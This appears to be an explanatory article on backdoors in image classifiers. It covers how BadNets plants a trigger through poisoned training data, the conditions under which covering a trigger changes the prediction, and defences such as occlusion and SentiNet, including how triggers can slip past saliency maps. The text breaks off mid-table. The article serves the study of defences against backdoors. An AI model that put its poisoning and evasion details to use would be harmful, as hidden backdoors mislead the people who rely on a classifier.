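# Covering part of an image to find a backdoor trigger: why the prediction changes, and where the method fails

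## Backdoors, triggers and the practice of covering parts of an image

A backdoor in an image classifier is a behaviour that someone planted during training and that appears only when an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. When the image contains the trigger, the classifier outputs whatever the attacker chose, usually one fixed class called the target class. Otherwise it works as its owner expects. A trigger can be as simple as a small yellow square on a stop sign. Because such a pattern sits in one place, covering it usually restores the correct answer. Since 2018 researchers have built defences that use this effect by covering parts of a suspicious image one after another and looking for the spot where doing so changes the output.

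Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered, often invisibly, so that a model that has not been tampered with misclassifies them. Wang, Yao and colleagues describe two differences in *Neural Cleanse*. A backdoor trigger works on many images, while an adversarial alteration works only on the image it was made for. A backdoor also requires tampering with the model first, which an adversarial example does not. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), also lists the two as separate kinds of attack.

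### From class scores to a prediction

A classifier takes in an image as a long list of pixel values and passes it through many layers of arithmetic. The last layer produces one number for each class, the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(m))]

Here z(i) is the logit of class i and m is the number of classes. The prediction is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit because softmax keeps the order of the logits.

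A sign classifier with three classes might give a photograph logits of 4 for "stop", 1 for "speed limit" and 0 for "warning". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the prediction is "stop". If mud on the sign lowers only the "stop" logit, from 4 to 2, the probability of "stop" falls to about 67%, but the prediction stays the same. It changes to "speed limit" only when the "stop" logit falls below 1. A score can therefore change a lot without changing the predicted class, and anyone who sees only the predicted class will miss that change.

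### How BadNets planted a backdoor

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which considers a user who pays someone else to train a network or downloads a trained one. The user does not fully trust the supplier, so he tests the network on labelled images he has kept back and accepts it only if its accuracy is high enough.

The attack works through the training data. The attacker copies a random selection of the training images, adds the trigger to each copy, gives the copies the label he wants triggered images to receive, and trains the network on the original images and the copies together. The design of the network stays as the user specified it. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors on the labels, and when a sticker always comes with the label "speed limit", learning to predict that label from the sticker is a very easy way to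 reduce them.

Gu and colleagues ran their main test on 8,612 images of US traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Each trigger was meant to make the network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

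| Network | Accuracy on clean images, average of the classes | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest baseline | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

They also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that the backdoor can work outside a dataset, but a single photograph is little evidence of how often it does.

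The last two columns of the table hold the two kinds of figure that nearly all later work reports. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's intended result. In a survey of the field, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write them as probabilities over a test set:

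clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]

attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = target class ]

where f is the model, x an image, y its true class and T the operation that adds the trigger. An attacker wants both to be high. A defender wants to push the second down without losing much of the first.

Read literally, the second formula also counts images that already belonged to the target class. With ten equally common classes, an accurate model with no backdoor would score about 10%, so an attack success rate of that size after a defence does not necessarily mean that the backdoor still works. The stop-sign figures avoid this problem because they count only stop signs.

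### Why clean tests miss it

The user's check is sensible, but it fails because the images he kept back contain no triggers. They measure only clean accuracy, which a backdoor can leave almost unchanged. Gu and colleagues' clearest example used handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. Across all 90 pairs of true digit and false digit, the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, and for some pairs it was slightly lower. On triggered digits, the backdoored network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time.

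The averages in the traffic-sign table slightly understate the attacker's risk of being detected. With the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 12 points, which someone would have noticed by comparing each class with the results of an honestly trained network. But a user who needs a supplier has no such network to compare with. The gap would look like ordinary bad training anyway, since nothing about it points to a sticker.

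Retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor either. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on US traffic signs and retrained its last three layers to recognise Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded it might do. The retrained network reached 74.9% accuracy on clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for a network retrained from an original without a backdoor. When the trigger was present, the backdoored network's accuracy fell to 61.6%.

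Users can't find triggers by testing every possible input, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, there are too many. A coloured patch of only 4 by 4 pixels has 48 colour values with 256 settings each, which makes more than 10 to the power of 115 different patches, even before counting the places each could go on the image. A network probably responds to near matches of its trigger as well, which makes the search smaller, but it is still far too large for blind guessing.

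### What the defender can see

A defender's options depend on their access to the model. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes the usual levels. A white-box defender has the model's weights and possibly its training data. A black-box defender can only submit images and see the model's outputs. A grey-box defender has something in between, such as part of the weights or some validation data.

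In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang and colleagues computed, for each class, the smallest pattern that would make the network assign images from all the other classes to that class. They took an abnormally small pattern as a sign of a backdoor. This defence requires the trained network and a set of correctly labelled images. Someone who uses a classifier through a company's prediction service has only the service, and perhaps one image whose label looks wrong.

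Some black-box services return a probability for every class, while others return only the name of the most probable class. As the muddy stop sign example showed, the full set of probabilities gives much more information.

### Covering an image piece by piece

Occlusion means covering or replacing part of an input to see how the output changes. It suits a black-box defender, but it is older than BadNets and was not developed for security. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used it to test whether a classifier was identifying the object in a photograph or relying on the surroundings. They covered part of the photograph with a grey square, ran the classifier, then moved the square and ran it again.

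Zeiler and Fergus moved the square across the image in fixed steps, from left to right and top to bottom. At each position they recorded the probability of the correct class, and they plotted these probabilities as a map. Low values on the map mark places where the square hid something the classifier relied on. They also mapped the most probable class at each position.

Their best-known photograph shows a pomeranian with a ball. For most positions of the square, the top class was "pomeranian". When the square hid the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the prediction became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the lettering on the car produced the strongest response inside the network, but the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel. In a picture with several objects, the strongest internal response came from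 faces, but the prediction depended on a dog. In both of these pictures, covering parts of the image revealed what the prediction depended on, while looking for the strongest internal response would have led to the wrong spot. These three examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

A few details matter for everything that people later did with the method. One common way to turn the recorded scores into a heat map, which *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) gives as an algorithm, is to credit every covered pixel with the share of the score that was lost:

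credit = 1 − (score with the square) / (score without it)

If the score falls from 0.90 to 0.09, each pixel under the square receives a credit of 0.9. The algorithm adds up the credits from all positions and rescales the total. The result is one kind of saliency map, a heat map of how much each part of an input contributes to the prediction.

A region's credit can also be negative, since covering it sometimes raises the score. The appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on another way of drawing such maps, sensibly interprets a fall in the score to mean that the hidden region was evidence for the class, and a rise to mean that the region may have held evidence for a competing class. The same appendix compares covering squares from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels on a photograph of a cat and chooses 35 by 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. That choice was based on how the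 map looks, but for a defender the size of the square also determines whether it hides the whole trigger.

The method is slow. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a 35-pixel square that moves 5 pixels at a time has 38 positions in each direction, so a single map takes 1,444 runs of the classifier. But occlusion requires no knowledge of the model's structure, weights or gradients (the derivatives that many other saliency methods rely on), as *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) notes. The map of top classes does not need probabilities either, so a defender can draw it with access only to a prediction service.

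### Can the same procedure show where a trigger is?

If hiding the dog's face lowers the score for "pomeranian", hiding the sticker on a triggered stop sign should lower the score for "speed limit". Here the predicted class is wrong, and the defender hopes its score will fall. A 2019 defence introduced the term "trigger blocker" for the covering patch.

Researchers who study saliency maps have relied on the same expectation to test the maps. Normally nobody knows which pixels a network used, so nobody can say whether a map is right. In a backdoored network the attacker knows, so *What Do You See?* (2020) plants triggers and checks the maps against their known positions.

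Most methods do badly on this kind of test. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) reports a comparison on 100 images with trigger patches. The baseline was an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines contours and uses no information about the network. Several saliency methods beat it modestly on average, but only occlusion beat it consistently. This is encouraging for the defender, though the baseline is weak, and the same paper warns that occlusion is known to struggle with small features, large features and sets of features.

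The network that changed the pomeranian's label to "tennis ball" had no backdoor. The label changed because the square hid the main subject of the photograph. A change in the predicted class therefore shows that the hidden region mattered to the prediction, but not that it contained a trigger.

How far the warning about feature size bites depends on the trigger, and triggers come in several forms. The survey by Abbasi and colleagues describes most of them, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy give a similar list for 2026:

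- A patch trigger is a compact and often visible pattern in one place, like the yellow square.
- A blended trigger is a faint pattern mixed into a large part or all of the image, so there is no one spot to cover.
- A distributed trigger consists of several separate pieces, such as the small scattered squares in *BadPatches* (2025).
- A sample-specific trigger is different in every image, typically because a second network generates a fresh pattern to fit each one.

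Abbasi and colleagues use "distributed" for backdoors that spread over many layers of a network or over many participants in joint training, regardless of where the pattern sits in the image. Sample-specific triggers make backdoors harder to distinguish from adversarial examples, because a pattern made for one image may not work on another. The attacker must still have tampered with the model, but the defender can't rely on finding the same trigger in more than one image.

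## Why covering the trigger changes the prediction

A stop sign with a trigger sticker still has the shape and lettering of a stop sign, and a backdoored classifier still counts them as evidence for "stop". It outputs "speed limit" because the sticker adds more to the logit of that class than the sign itself adds to the logit of "stop". Covering the sticker removes that addition, so the classifier usually outputs "stop".

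### What poisoned training rewards

The number that training lowers is called the loss. For one image it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the loss of a backdoored network as two sums:

total loss = loss on clean images with their true labels + loss on triggered images with the target label

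The triggered images usually come from many classes, so only the trigger predicts the target label. To lower the second sum, the network must make the trigger add enough to the target's logit to outweigh strong evidence for any other class. The loss keeps falling as the target's lead grows, so training favors a larger lead. With two classes, the loss is 0.69 when the logits are equal and about 0.02 when the target's logit is 4 higher.

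The first sum stops the network from ignoring the objects, because the same kinds of object also appear without the trigger and with their true labels, and the network has to classify those correctly. Wenger and colleagues found that the loss on clean images fell during training much as it did in a network without a backdoor. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) describes a defence that relies on the trigger being easy to learn, which makes networks learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones.

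### The condition for a changed prediction

Let t be the target class and z(i) the logit of class i on the triggered image. Covering a region lowers each logit by some amount d(i), which is negative if the logit rises. The prediction moves away from the target when, for at least one other class i,

d(t) − d(i) > z(t) − z(i)

The left side is how much more covering lowers the target's logit than class i's. The right side is the target's lead over class i. If covering affects only the target's logit, that logit must fall by more than its lead over the next-highest class.

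As a made-up example, suppose an object gives its true class a logit of 6, the target class a logit of 1, and all other classes much lower logits. A trigger adds 9 to the target's logit, so the target leads by 10 to 6. Suppose also that the trigger's effect is proportional to how much of it is visible, and that hiding a certain part of the object lowers the true class's logit by 2.

| What the blocker hides | Target logit | True-class logit | Probability of the target | Prediction |
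|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 6 | 98.2% | target |
| The whole trigger | 1 | 6 | 0.7% | true class |
| Half of the trigger | 5.5 | 6 | 37.8% | true class |
| A quarter of the trigger | 7.75 | 6 | 85.2% | target |
| Part of the object | 10 | 4 | 99.8% | target |
| Half of the trigger and part of the object | 5.5 | 4 | 81.8% | target |

The target class leads by 4, and the trigger contributes 9 to that lead, so a blocker has to hide just over 44% of the trigger to change the prediction. Hiding a quarter of it lowers the target's probability by 13 percentage points but leaves the prediction unchanged.

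In the last row, the blocker hides enough of the trigger that the prediction would change if the object were fully visible. But the blocker also hides part of the object, so the target stays ahead. Many triggers sit on the object, like the yellow square on the stop sign, so a larger blocker is not always better. The target can also stay ahead when the trigger's pieces lie far apart, because a single blocker hides too little of the trigger.

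### Evidence from inside backdoored networks

The illustration assumes that the evidence for the true class remains when the trigger is present, and that the trigger works mainly by raising the target class's logit. Three 2026 papers on the internals of backdoored networks largely support both assumptions.

In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) computed a network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, for 100 images with and without the trigger. They averaged the differences to get a direction, which describes how the trigger typically shifts the activations. They then subtracted this direction from the activations of triggered images and let the network finish its computation.

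Because the direction is an average over many images, subtracting it adds no information about the object in any particular image. If the network then predicts the true label, the evidence for that label must still have been present in the network. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a network with a BadNets trigger gave the true label for only 5.27% of triggered images. Subtracting the direction raised this to 91.66%, almost the same as the network's clean accuracy of 91.84%. Ahlers and colleagues tested 21 combinations of network, dataset and attack, and in 10 of them the recovered accuracy came within one percentage point of clean accuracy. The worst result was 84.10% against a clean accuracy of 97.51%, for a sample-specific trigger on German traffic signs.

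The recovery depends on where in the network the subtraction happens. For a blended trigger on CIFAR-10, subtracting after the first layer restored accuracy to 92.97%, but subtracting after the last block of layers restored it to only 50.55%. Ahlers and colleagues suggest that later layers discard image content, so some of the evidence for the true class is lost by the end of the network. Covering avoids this problem because it changes the image before any layer has processed it.

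The second assumption concerns the final step from activations to logits. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) computed a trigger direction in a similar way and multiplied it by the last layer's weights to find how it changes each logit. It raised the target class's logit by a large amount and changed every other logit only slightly.

They also took 100 clean CIFAR-10 images and moved their activations along the direction in small steps. The target's average probability started at about 7%, reached about 90% at 60% of the full distance, and approached 100% at the full distance. Softmax produces this kind of S-shaped curve when one logit rises steadily and the others stay put:

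p(t) = 1 / (1 + sum over the other classes of exp(z(i) − z(t)))

The curve implies that removing 40% of the trigger's effect often leaves the target class well ahead. The images varied widely between 30% and 70% of the distance, so the same blocker could change the prediction on one image but not on another. The curve measures distance in activations, so hiding 40% of a trigger's pixels may remove more or less than 40% of its effect.

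In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) found a similar direction in a different kind of network. A vision transformer splits an image into square patches, processes them as a sequence, and usually gathers the information for its prediction in one special token. Across 33 backdoored models, removing a single direction from the weights reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 2.1% to 64.7%, still well below accuracy on clean images. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of this gap to the damage the trigger itself does to the image.

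They computed the direction from a trigger they already knew, so the result explains how backdoors work but is of little use to a defender. An exception is that the method did not remove a blended trigger from models trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

### The same change without a trigger

Suppose that on a clean image the true class has a logit of 6 and another class has 5. If a blocker lowers the true class's logit by 2 and leaves the other at 5, the prediction changes to the other class. The condition is the same as before, except that the true class now starts in the lead. The prediction changes because the reduction of 2 is larger than the lead of 1.

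A transition is a change in the predicted class caused by placing a blocker on an image. A transition, such as the pomeranian becoming a "tennis ball", shows that the hidden region affected the prediction, but not that it contained a trigger. Transitions are more likely when the top two classes have similar scores, so a blurry or cluttered photograph can produce several even in a network without a backdoor.

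Unlike most image regions, a trigger also works on other images. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) illustrates this with a trigger of one dark pixel in the lower right corner. If someone pastes the region around that pixel into the same position on several clean images, the backdoored network gives them all the target label. A region copied from a clean image is much less likely to make the network give them all the same label. Pasting a suspected region onto clean images in this way is the confirmation test.

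A pattern that passes the confirmation test was not necessarily planted by an attacker. *TABOR* (2019), which presents a method for reconstructing triggers, reports a search for patterns that behave like triggers in traffic-sign classifiers. The search found the planted trigger, but also patterns of similar size and shape in places where the planted trigger could not have been. *TABOR* calls these naturally existing backdoors. They can change predictions just as a planted trigger does, so a defender may want to cover them too.

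### Moving and recolouring a trigger

The network's response to a trigger can depend on very small details. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained VGG-19 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 images with a 3 by 3 square of black and grey pixels in one corner, then tested what happened when the trigger in a new image differed from the one in training. In a fuller version, *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020), they calculate the attack success rate only on images from outside the target class.

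Moving the square by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. The images are 32 pixels wide, so this is a shift of less than a tenth of the width. Changing the whole image had an even larger effect:

| Change to the triggered image | Attack success rate, VGG-19 | Attack success rate, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Mirror it left to right | 1.1% | 0.8% |
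| Shrink it by 2 pixels and pad the edges | 22.7% | 14.9% |
| Shrink it by 4 pixels and pad the edges | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Mirroring the image moves the whole square to the opposite corner without hiding any of it, yet the backdoor hardly responds. These networks had learned a particular pattern in a particular place, so covering only part of such a pattern may well be enough to stop the backdoor from activating.

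This fragility comes from the training data. When Li and colleagues randomly mirrored and shrank the poisoned images during training, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time under every change in the table. They also printed a few triggered images and photographed them from different distances. The trigger failed on these photographs after standard training, but worked on all of them after training with the random changes. A defender who finds that a small shift disables one trigger therefore can't assume it will disable another.

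Later work on vision transformers supports the idea that detecting a fixed pattern depends on its position. Karayalçin and colleagues found that fixed triggers reach the special token in later layers than faint triggers do. They explain that a network can detect a faint trigger in each patch separately, whereas a fixed pattern needs detectors tied to particular positions. By contrast, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that the position of the trigger words in a prompt had little effect on two backdoored chat language models, and that words other than the original trigger also activated the backdoor.

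In their other test, Li and colleagues changed the brightness of the trigger's grey pixels, which was originally 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The trigger's other pixels were black, with a brightness of 0. Making the grey darker sharply reduced the attack success rate, but making it brighter had almost no effect. Setting the grey to 0 turns the whole square black, as a black 3 by 3 blocker over the trigger would, so this setting also tests covering.

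The results for brighter triggers show that the proportional effect in the worked example is only a rough assumption. Doubling the brightness of the grey pixels did not noticeably change the attack's strength, though the attack already succeeded every time, so the test could not have measured an increase. Li and colleagues also caution that they changed only pixel values and that a trigger's appearance can vary in many other ways.

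### The earrings that failed as a trigger

A trigger in the right place can still have too little effect on the prediction. Wenger and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with and without seven objects: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They used the 3,205 photographs to plant backdoors in three face-recognition networks. Each backdoor used one object as its trigger, and photographs with the trigger made up 25% of the training data.

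Six of the objects worked well, with attack success rates of 94% or higher in 17 of the 18 combinations of object and network. The exception was white tape on DenseNet, at 81%. Earrings reached only 69% on VGG16, 85% on DenseNet and 58% on ResNet50. They also lowered clean accuracy, which fell to 63% on DenseNet.

The earrings' size was unlikely to explain their low success rate, since the tattoos were about as small and worked. Wenger and colleagues therefore edited the photographs to put the earrings in the middle of the face and trained the networks again. On VGG16, the success rate rose to 99%. When they moved the other objects from the face to the neck, the success rate fell from 99% to 81% for the sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for the bandana. Wenger and colleagues conclude that triggers for face recognition fail when they are not on the face.

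The results for DenseNet complicate that conclusion. Sunglasses at the neck still reached a 100% attack success rate and the bandana 95%, but clean accuracy dropped to 82% and 64%. A trigger away from the face can apparently score a high attack success rate when the network also assigns many people without the trigger to the target class. Wenger and colleagues attribute this to the network picking up facial features from the poisoned photographs and associating them with the target. A saliency map of a network with the earring backdoor supports this explanation, because it highlighted the face in photographs both with and without earrings.

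Wenger and colleagues did not test blockers on these photographs. But the condition on the logits implies that covering the earrings should remove little evidence for the target, because little of it came from the earrings. Covering the face could change the prediction, and a defender would then suspect the wrong region.

The limit probably comes partly from how the networks were built. Wenger and colleagues started with networks that could already recognise faces and adjusted only the last layers, so the earlier layers had little chance to learn about objects at the edge of the head. Placing a trigger at the edge of an image does not by itself make it weak, since Li and colleagues' corner square reached 100%.

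### The cover is also input

The network processes a blocker's pixels like any others, so the change d(i) in the condition is the evidence the blocker hides minus the evidence it adds. In the worked example, a cover that hides the whole trigger but adds 6 to the target leaves the target ahead 7 to 6. In the simplest case, a plain yellow blocker on a plain yellow trigger may leave the backdoor active. A blocker can also favour a third class, so that the prediction moves away from the target but not back to the correct class.

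A cover can resemble a trigger without copying it. Qiao (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, found that a network trained on one trigger also responds to a range of related patterns. Wenger and colleagues measured how wide that range can be with 26 everyday accessories, including masks, scarves, headbands and jewellery. In networks with a backdoor triggered by a bandana, more than half of the accessories activated the backdoor over 50% of the time, and hats and headbands did so especially often.

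The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The accessories activated it about 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses activated it at all. This was because three volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean photographs, so the network had learned that glasses alone do not indicate the target. When Wenger and colleagues left those three people out of the training data, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. The clean images therefore partly determine how different a cover has to be from the trigger. Few training sets are likely to contain plain squares pasted over objects, so a network may not have learned that such a cover does not indicate the target.

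Abad and colleagues also found patterns that look quite different from the original trigger but shift the activations in the same direction. They used a step-by-step search to compute each pattern for a particular image, so a plain blocker is unlikely to match one by accident.

Texture matters as well as colour. Li and colleagues' trigger stopped working as its grey pixels darkened towards black, but kept working when those pixels turned white next to the black ones. Against that trigger, a uniform dark cover would be safer than one with a pattern of light and dark pixels.

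A cover's colour can push the prediction towards a class even when its shape doesn't resemble the trigger. *Color Matters* (2026) compares black and white versions of the same objects as triggers in a hair-colour classifier that many participants trained jointly. When the attacker wanted black hair classified as blond, a white mask succeeded 86.10% of the time and a black mask 71.80%. When the attacker wanted blond hair classified as black, the black mask succeeded 99.80% of the time and the white mask 95.50%. This is probably because dark pixels already count slightly towards "black hair". If so, a black cover would also raise the score for that class, whether or not the image contained a trigger.

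A defender who does not know the trigger might choose a cover colour that resembles it, so colour is part of a blocker's design, as in NEO, the 2019 defence that introduced the term "blocker". Repeating the search with a second, very different colour makes it less likely that both covers resemble the trigger, but doubles the number of classifier runs.

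## 2018: Testing a suspicious region on other images

Covering one position after another can take more than a thousand classifier runs for a single image, and a change in the prediction still doesn't prove that the image contains a trigger. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, December 2018) reduces both problems by using a saliency map to pick out a few suspicious regions and then applying the confirmation test to each.

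SentiNet looks for any small, connected region that changes the network's prediction on many different images. Such regions include localised triggers and adversarial patches, which are stickers designed to fool a network that nobody has tampered with. The defender needs a set of clean images but no examples of the attack. The method also requires white-box access, because the saliency map is computed from the network's internal values.

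### How Grad-CAM finds the region

The map comes from Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. A convolutional network, the most common kind of image classifier in 2018, slides many small filters over the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, the feature map, with high values wherever the filter found its pattern. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps from one of the last layers and gives each of them a weight for the class in question:

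weight(k, c) = (1/Z) × sum over all cells (i, j) of ∂z(c) / ∂A(k, i, j)

Here A(k, i, j) is the value of feature map k in cell (i, j), z(c) is the logit of class c, and Z is the number of cells. The derivative is the rate at which the logit rises as that value rises, so the weight is the average effect of the feature map on the class. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted feature maps in each cell and sets negative totals to zero:

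heat(c, i, j) = max(0, sum over k of weight(k, c) × A(k, i, j))

Suppose a backdoored sign classifier outputs "speed limit" for a stop sign with a sticker, and only three filters matter. With made-up numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| What the filter responds to | Value in the feature map | Weight for "speed limit" | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sticker | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| The sign's post | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
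| The octagonal outline | 3 | −0.2 | 0 (−0.6 before the cut-off) |

SentiNet keeps every part of the map with at least 15% of the maximum heat, the same threshold *Grad-CAM* used to draw boxes around objects. In the example the threshold is 0.6, so the sticker and the post both stay in the suspicious region. A low threshold is less likely to leave out part of the trigger, but it also lets in harmless parts of the image.

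To remove those harmless parts, SentiNet looks for other classes in the picture. An algorithm called selective search divides the image into segments along its edges and patterns, and the network classifies each segment separately. SentiNet takes the most confident predictions other than the original one (two for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), computes a Grad-CAM map for each, and subtracts their regions from the original prediction's region. In the example, subtracting the map for "stop" would leave the sticker, because that map would cover the outline and probably the post, which stop signs also have.

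Chou and colleagues illustrate the step with a face-recognition network, where the first map covered both the trigger and the face. SentiNet also keeps the original region as a candidate, in case the subtraction removes part of the trigger.

The subtraction works only if the maps for the two classes differ. *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that in a backdoored network, the map for the target class highlighted the trigger, while the map for the true class highlighted a different area. In a network without a backdoor, adding the trigger to the image hardly changed either map.

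### The confirmation test and its control

SentiNet pastes each candidate region onto a set of clean test images, 100 in these experiments, and counts how many the network then assigns to the suspect image's class. This count alone is hard to interpret for large regions, because a region that covers most of a test image hides the object in it and may change the prediction even without a trigger. As a control, SentiNet replaces the region's contents with an inert pattern of the same shape, usually random noise, pastes that onto the same images, and records the network's average confidence in its predictions. If the confidence stays high, covering that area has little effect on the network, so the region's contents must explain the changed predictions.

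| Pasted region | Test images that take the suspect's class | Confidence with the inert pattern | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, harmless | few | high | benign |
| Large, harmless | possibly many | low | benign |
| Small, with a trigger | many | high | malicious |
| Very large, with a trigger | many | low | may pass as benign |

SentiNet uses only clean images to learn the boundary between benign and malicious inputs. It computes both numbers for many clean images, takes the most extreme points, and fits a curve through them. It flags an image as an attack if it lies further beyond the curve than clean images typically do.

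The control has a small gap because it measures the network's confidence in whatever class it outputs, even if that class is wrong. If the network is confidently wrong about the noise-covered images, the noise would therefore appear harmless. An attacker who controls training could also teach the network to treat the inert pattern as a trigger. Chou and colleagues reply that the defender can choose the pattern after training and check how the network responds to it.

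The last row of the table gives a limit they measured. When they enlarged adversarial patches and made them more transparent, patches covering more than roughly 35% of the image fell on the benign side of the curve but still fooled the network about 90% of the time. They point out that a large enough picture of a real toaster would also make a network output "toaster", so it is unclear what counts as an attack at that size.

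The test also assumes that a trigger works on more than one image. It can therefore miss the sample-specific triggers that Abbasi and colleagues describe, even if the saliency map highlights them. NEO has its own version of the test, with the same weakness.

### What SentiNet detected

In tests by Chou and colleagues, SentiNet flagged an average of 96.22% of the attack images that fooled the network (its true positive rate) and let through an average of 95.36% of clean images (its true negative rate).

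| Network and attack | Successful attacks | Clean images | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, trigger added by altering a trained network (noise as inert pattern) | 368 | 400 | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| The same, with a checkerboard as inert pattern | 368 | 400 | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Traffic signs, yellow-flower trigger from poisoned training data | 134 | 145 | 85.0% | 86.9% |
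| ImageNet, one adversarial patch | 338 | 400 | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| ImageNet, two adversarial patches | 369 | 400 | 99.2% | 95.3% |
| ImageNet, printed patch filmed next to a banana | 541 frames | 610 frames | 93.7% | 90.2% |

The two averages equal the means of the first five rows. Those rows include the face-recognition network twice but not the printed patch, and two of them are for a network without a backdoor. If each backdoored network is counted once, with noise as the inert pattern, the averages are 92.1% and 93.4%.

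SentiNet did worst on the traffic-sign network, which Gu and colleagues had made for BadNets and which is the only one with a backdoor from poisoned training data. Chou and colleagues blame the coarse saliency map, which has 12 by 12 cells in this network and 16 by 16 in the face-recognition network. The extracted regions therefore probably included pieces of the sign as well as the flower.

*Explainability Matters* (2021) supports this explanation with an example from chest X-rays. Adding a trigger over the breastbone shifted the Grad-CAM map towards it, but a map from a middle layer located the trigger more precisely than one from the last convolutional layer.

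The small number of test classes may have contributed too. SentiNet's procedure counts every test image that ends up in the suspect's class, including those that already belonged to it. With three kinds of sign in equal numbers, these make up about a third of the test images, which narrows the gap between the counts for a harmless region and a trigger.

The averages understate how much the false alarms matter, because most images that a deployed classifier receives contain no trigger. If 10 images in 10,000 contained one, SentiNet would flag eight or nine of them at the traffic-sign rates, along with about 1,300 clean images. At the face-recognition rates, it would flag nearly all ten and about 25 clean images.

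Chou and colleagues estimate that SentiNet takes about 2.5 seconds per image, mostly for selective search. They allow 0.1 seconds for classifying the test images, although their implementation needed about 2.5 seconds for that step. They consider the estimated speed acceptable for face recognition but possibly too slow for a self-driving car.

### Can a trigger stay off the map?

Chou and colleagues argue that an attacker can't easily keep a trigger out of the saliency map. A trigger that works on most images does so because the network responds strongly to it. If Grad-CAM measures that response, making the trigger less salient should also make it less effective.

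They tested this with adversarial patches optimised both to fool an ImageNet network and to avoid showing up on its map. They tried different balances between the two aims, and for each balance they put each of 40 patches on 100 images. Even at the best balance, the patches achieved both aims on only about 10% of the images.

This is good evidence about patches used against a network that the attacker cannot change. But a backdoor attacker may have trained the network, and *What Do You See?* notes earlier work in which specially built networks produced saliency maps that highlighted irrelevant regions. Chou and colleagues also reproduced a chosen map by altering pixels across the whole image. They set that result aside because SentiNet is meant only for localised attacks, so their argument does not extend to blended triggers.

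Triggers can be hard to find with a saliency map even when nobody designed them to evade it. *What Do You See?* tested seven saliency methods on 36 backdoored networks and found that six failed to highlight the whole trigger. In one example, the trigger was an obvious yellow square in the corner of a photograph of a harvester, but the map highlighted the hay most strongly.

The paper measured each map by drawing a box around its most salient area. The overlap in the table below is the area shared by this box and the trigger, divided by the total area they cover together. The last column shows how often the network returned to the true class when the pixels inside the box were swapped for those of the original image. The figures are for Grad-CAM, with grey squares in the corner of the image:

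| Network | Trigger size in pixels | Overlap | True class restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 20 × 20 | 0.26 | 63% |
| VGG-16 | 40 × 40 | 0.17 | 13% |
| VGG-16 | 60 × 60 | 0.22 | 24% |
| ResNet-50 | 20 × 20 | 0.16 | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 40 × 40 | 0.59 | 100% |

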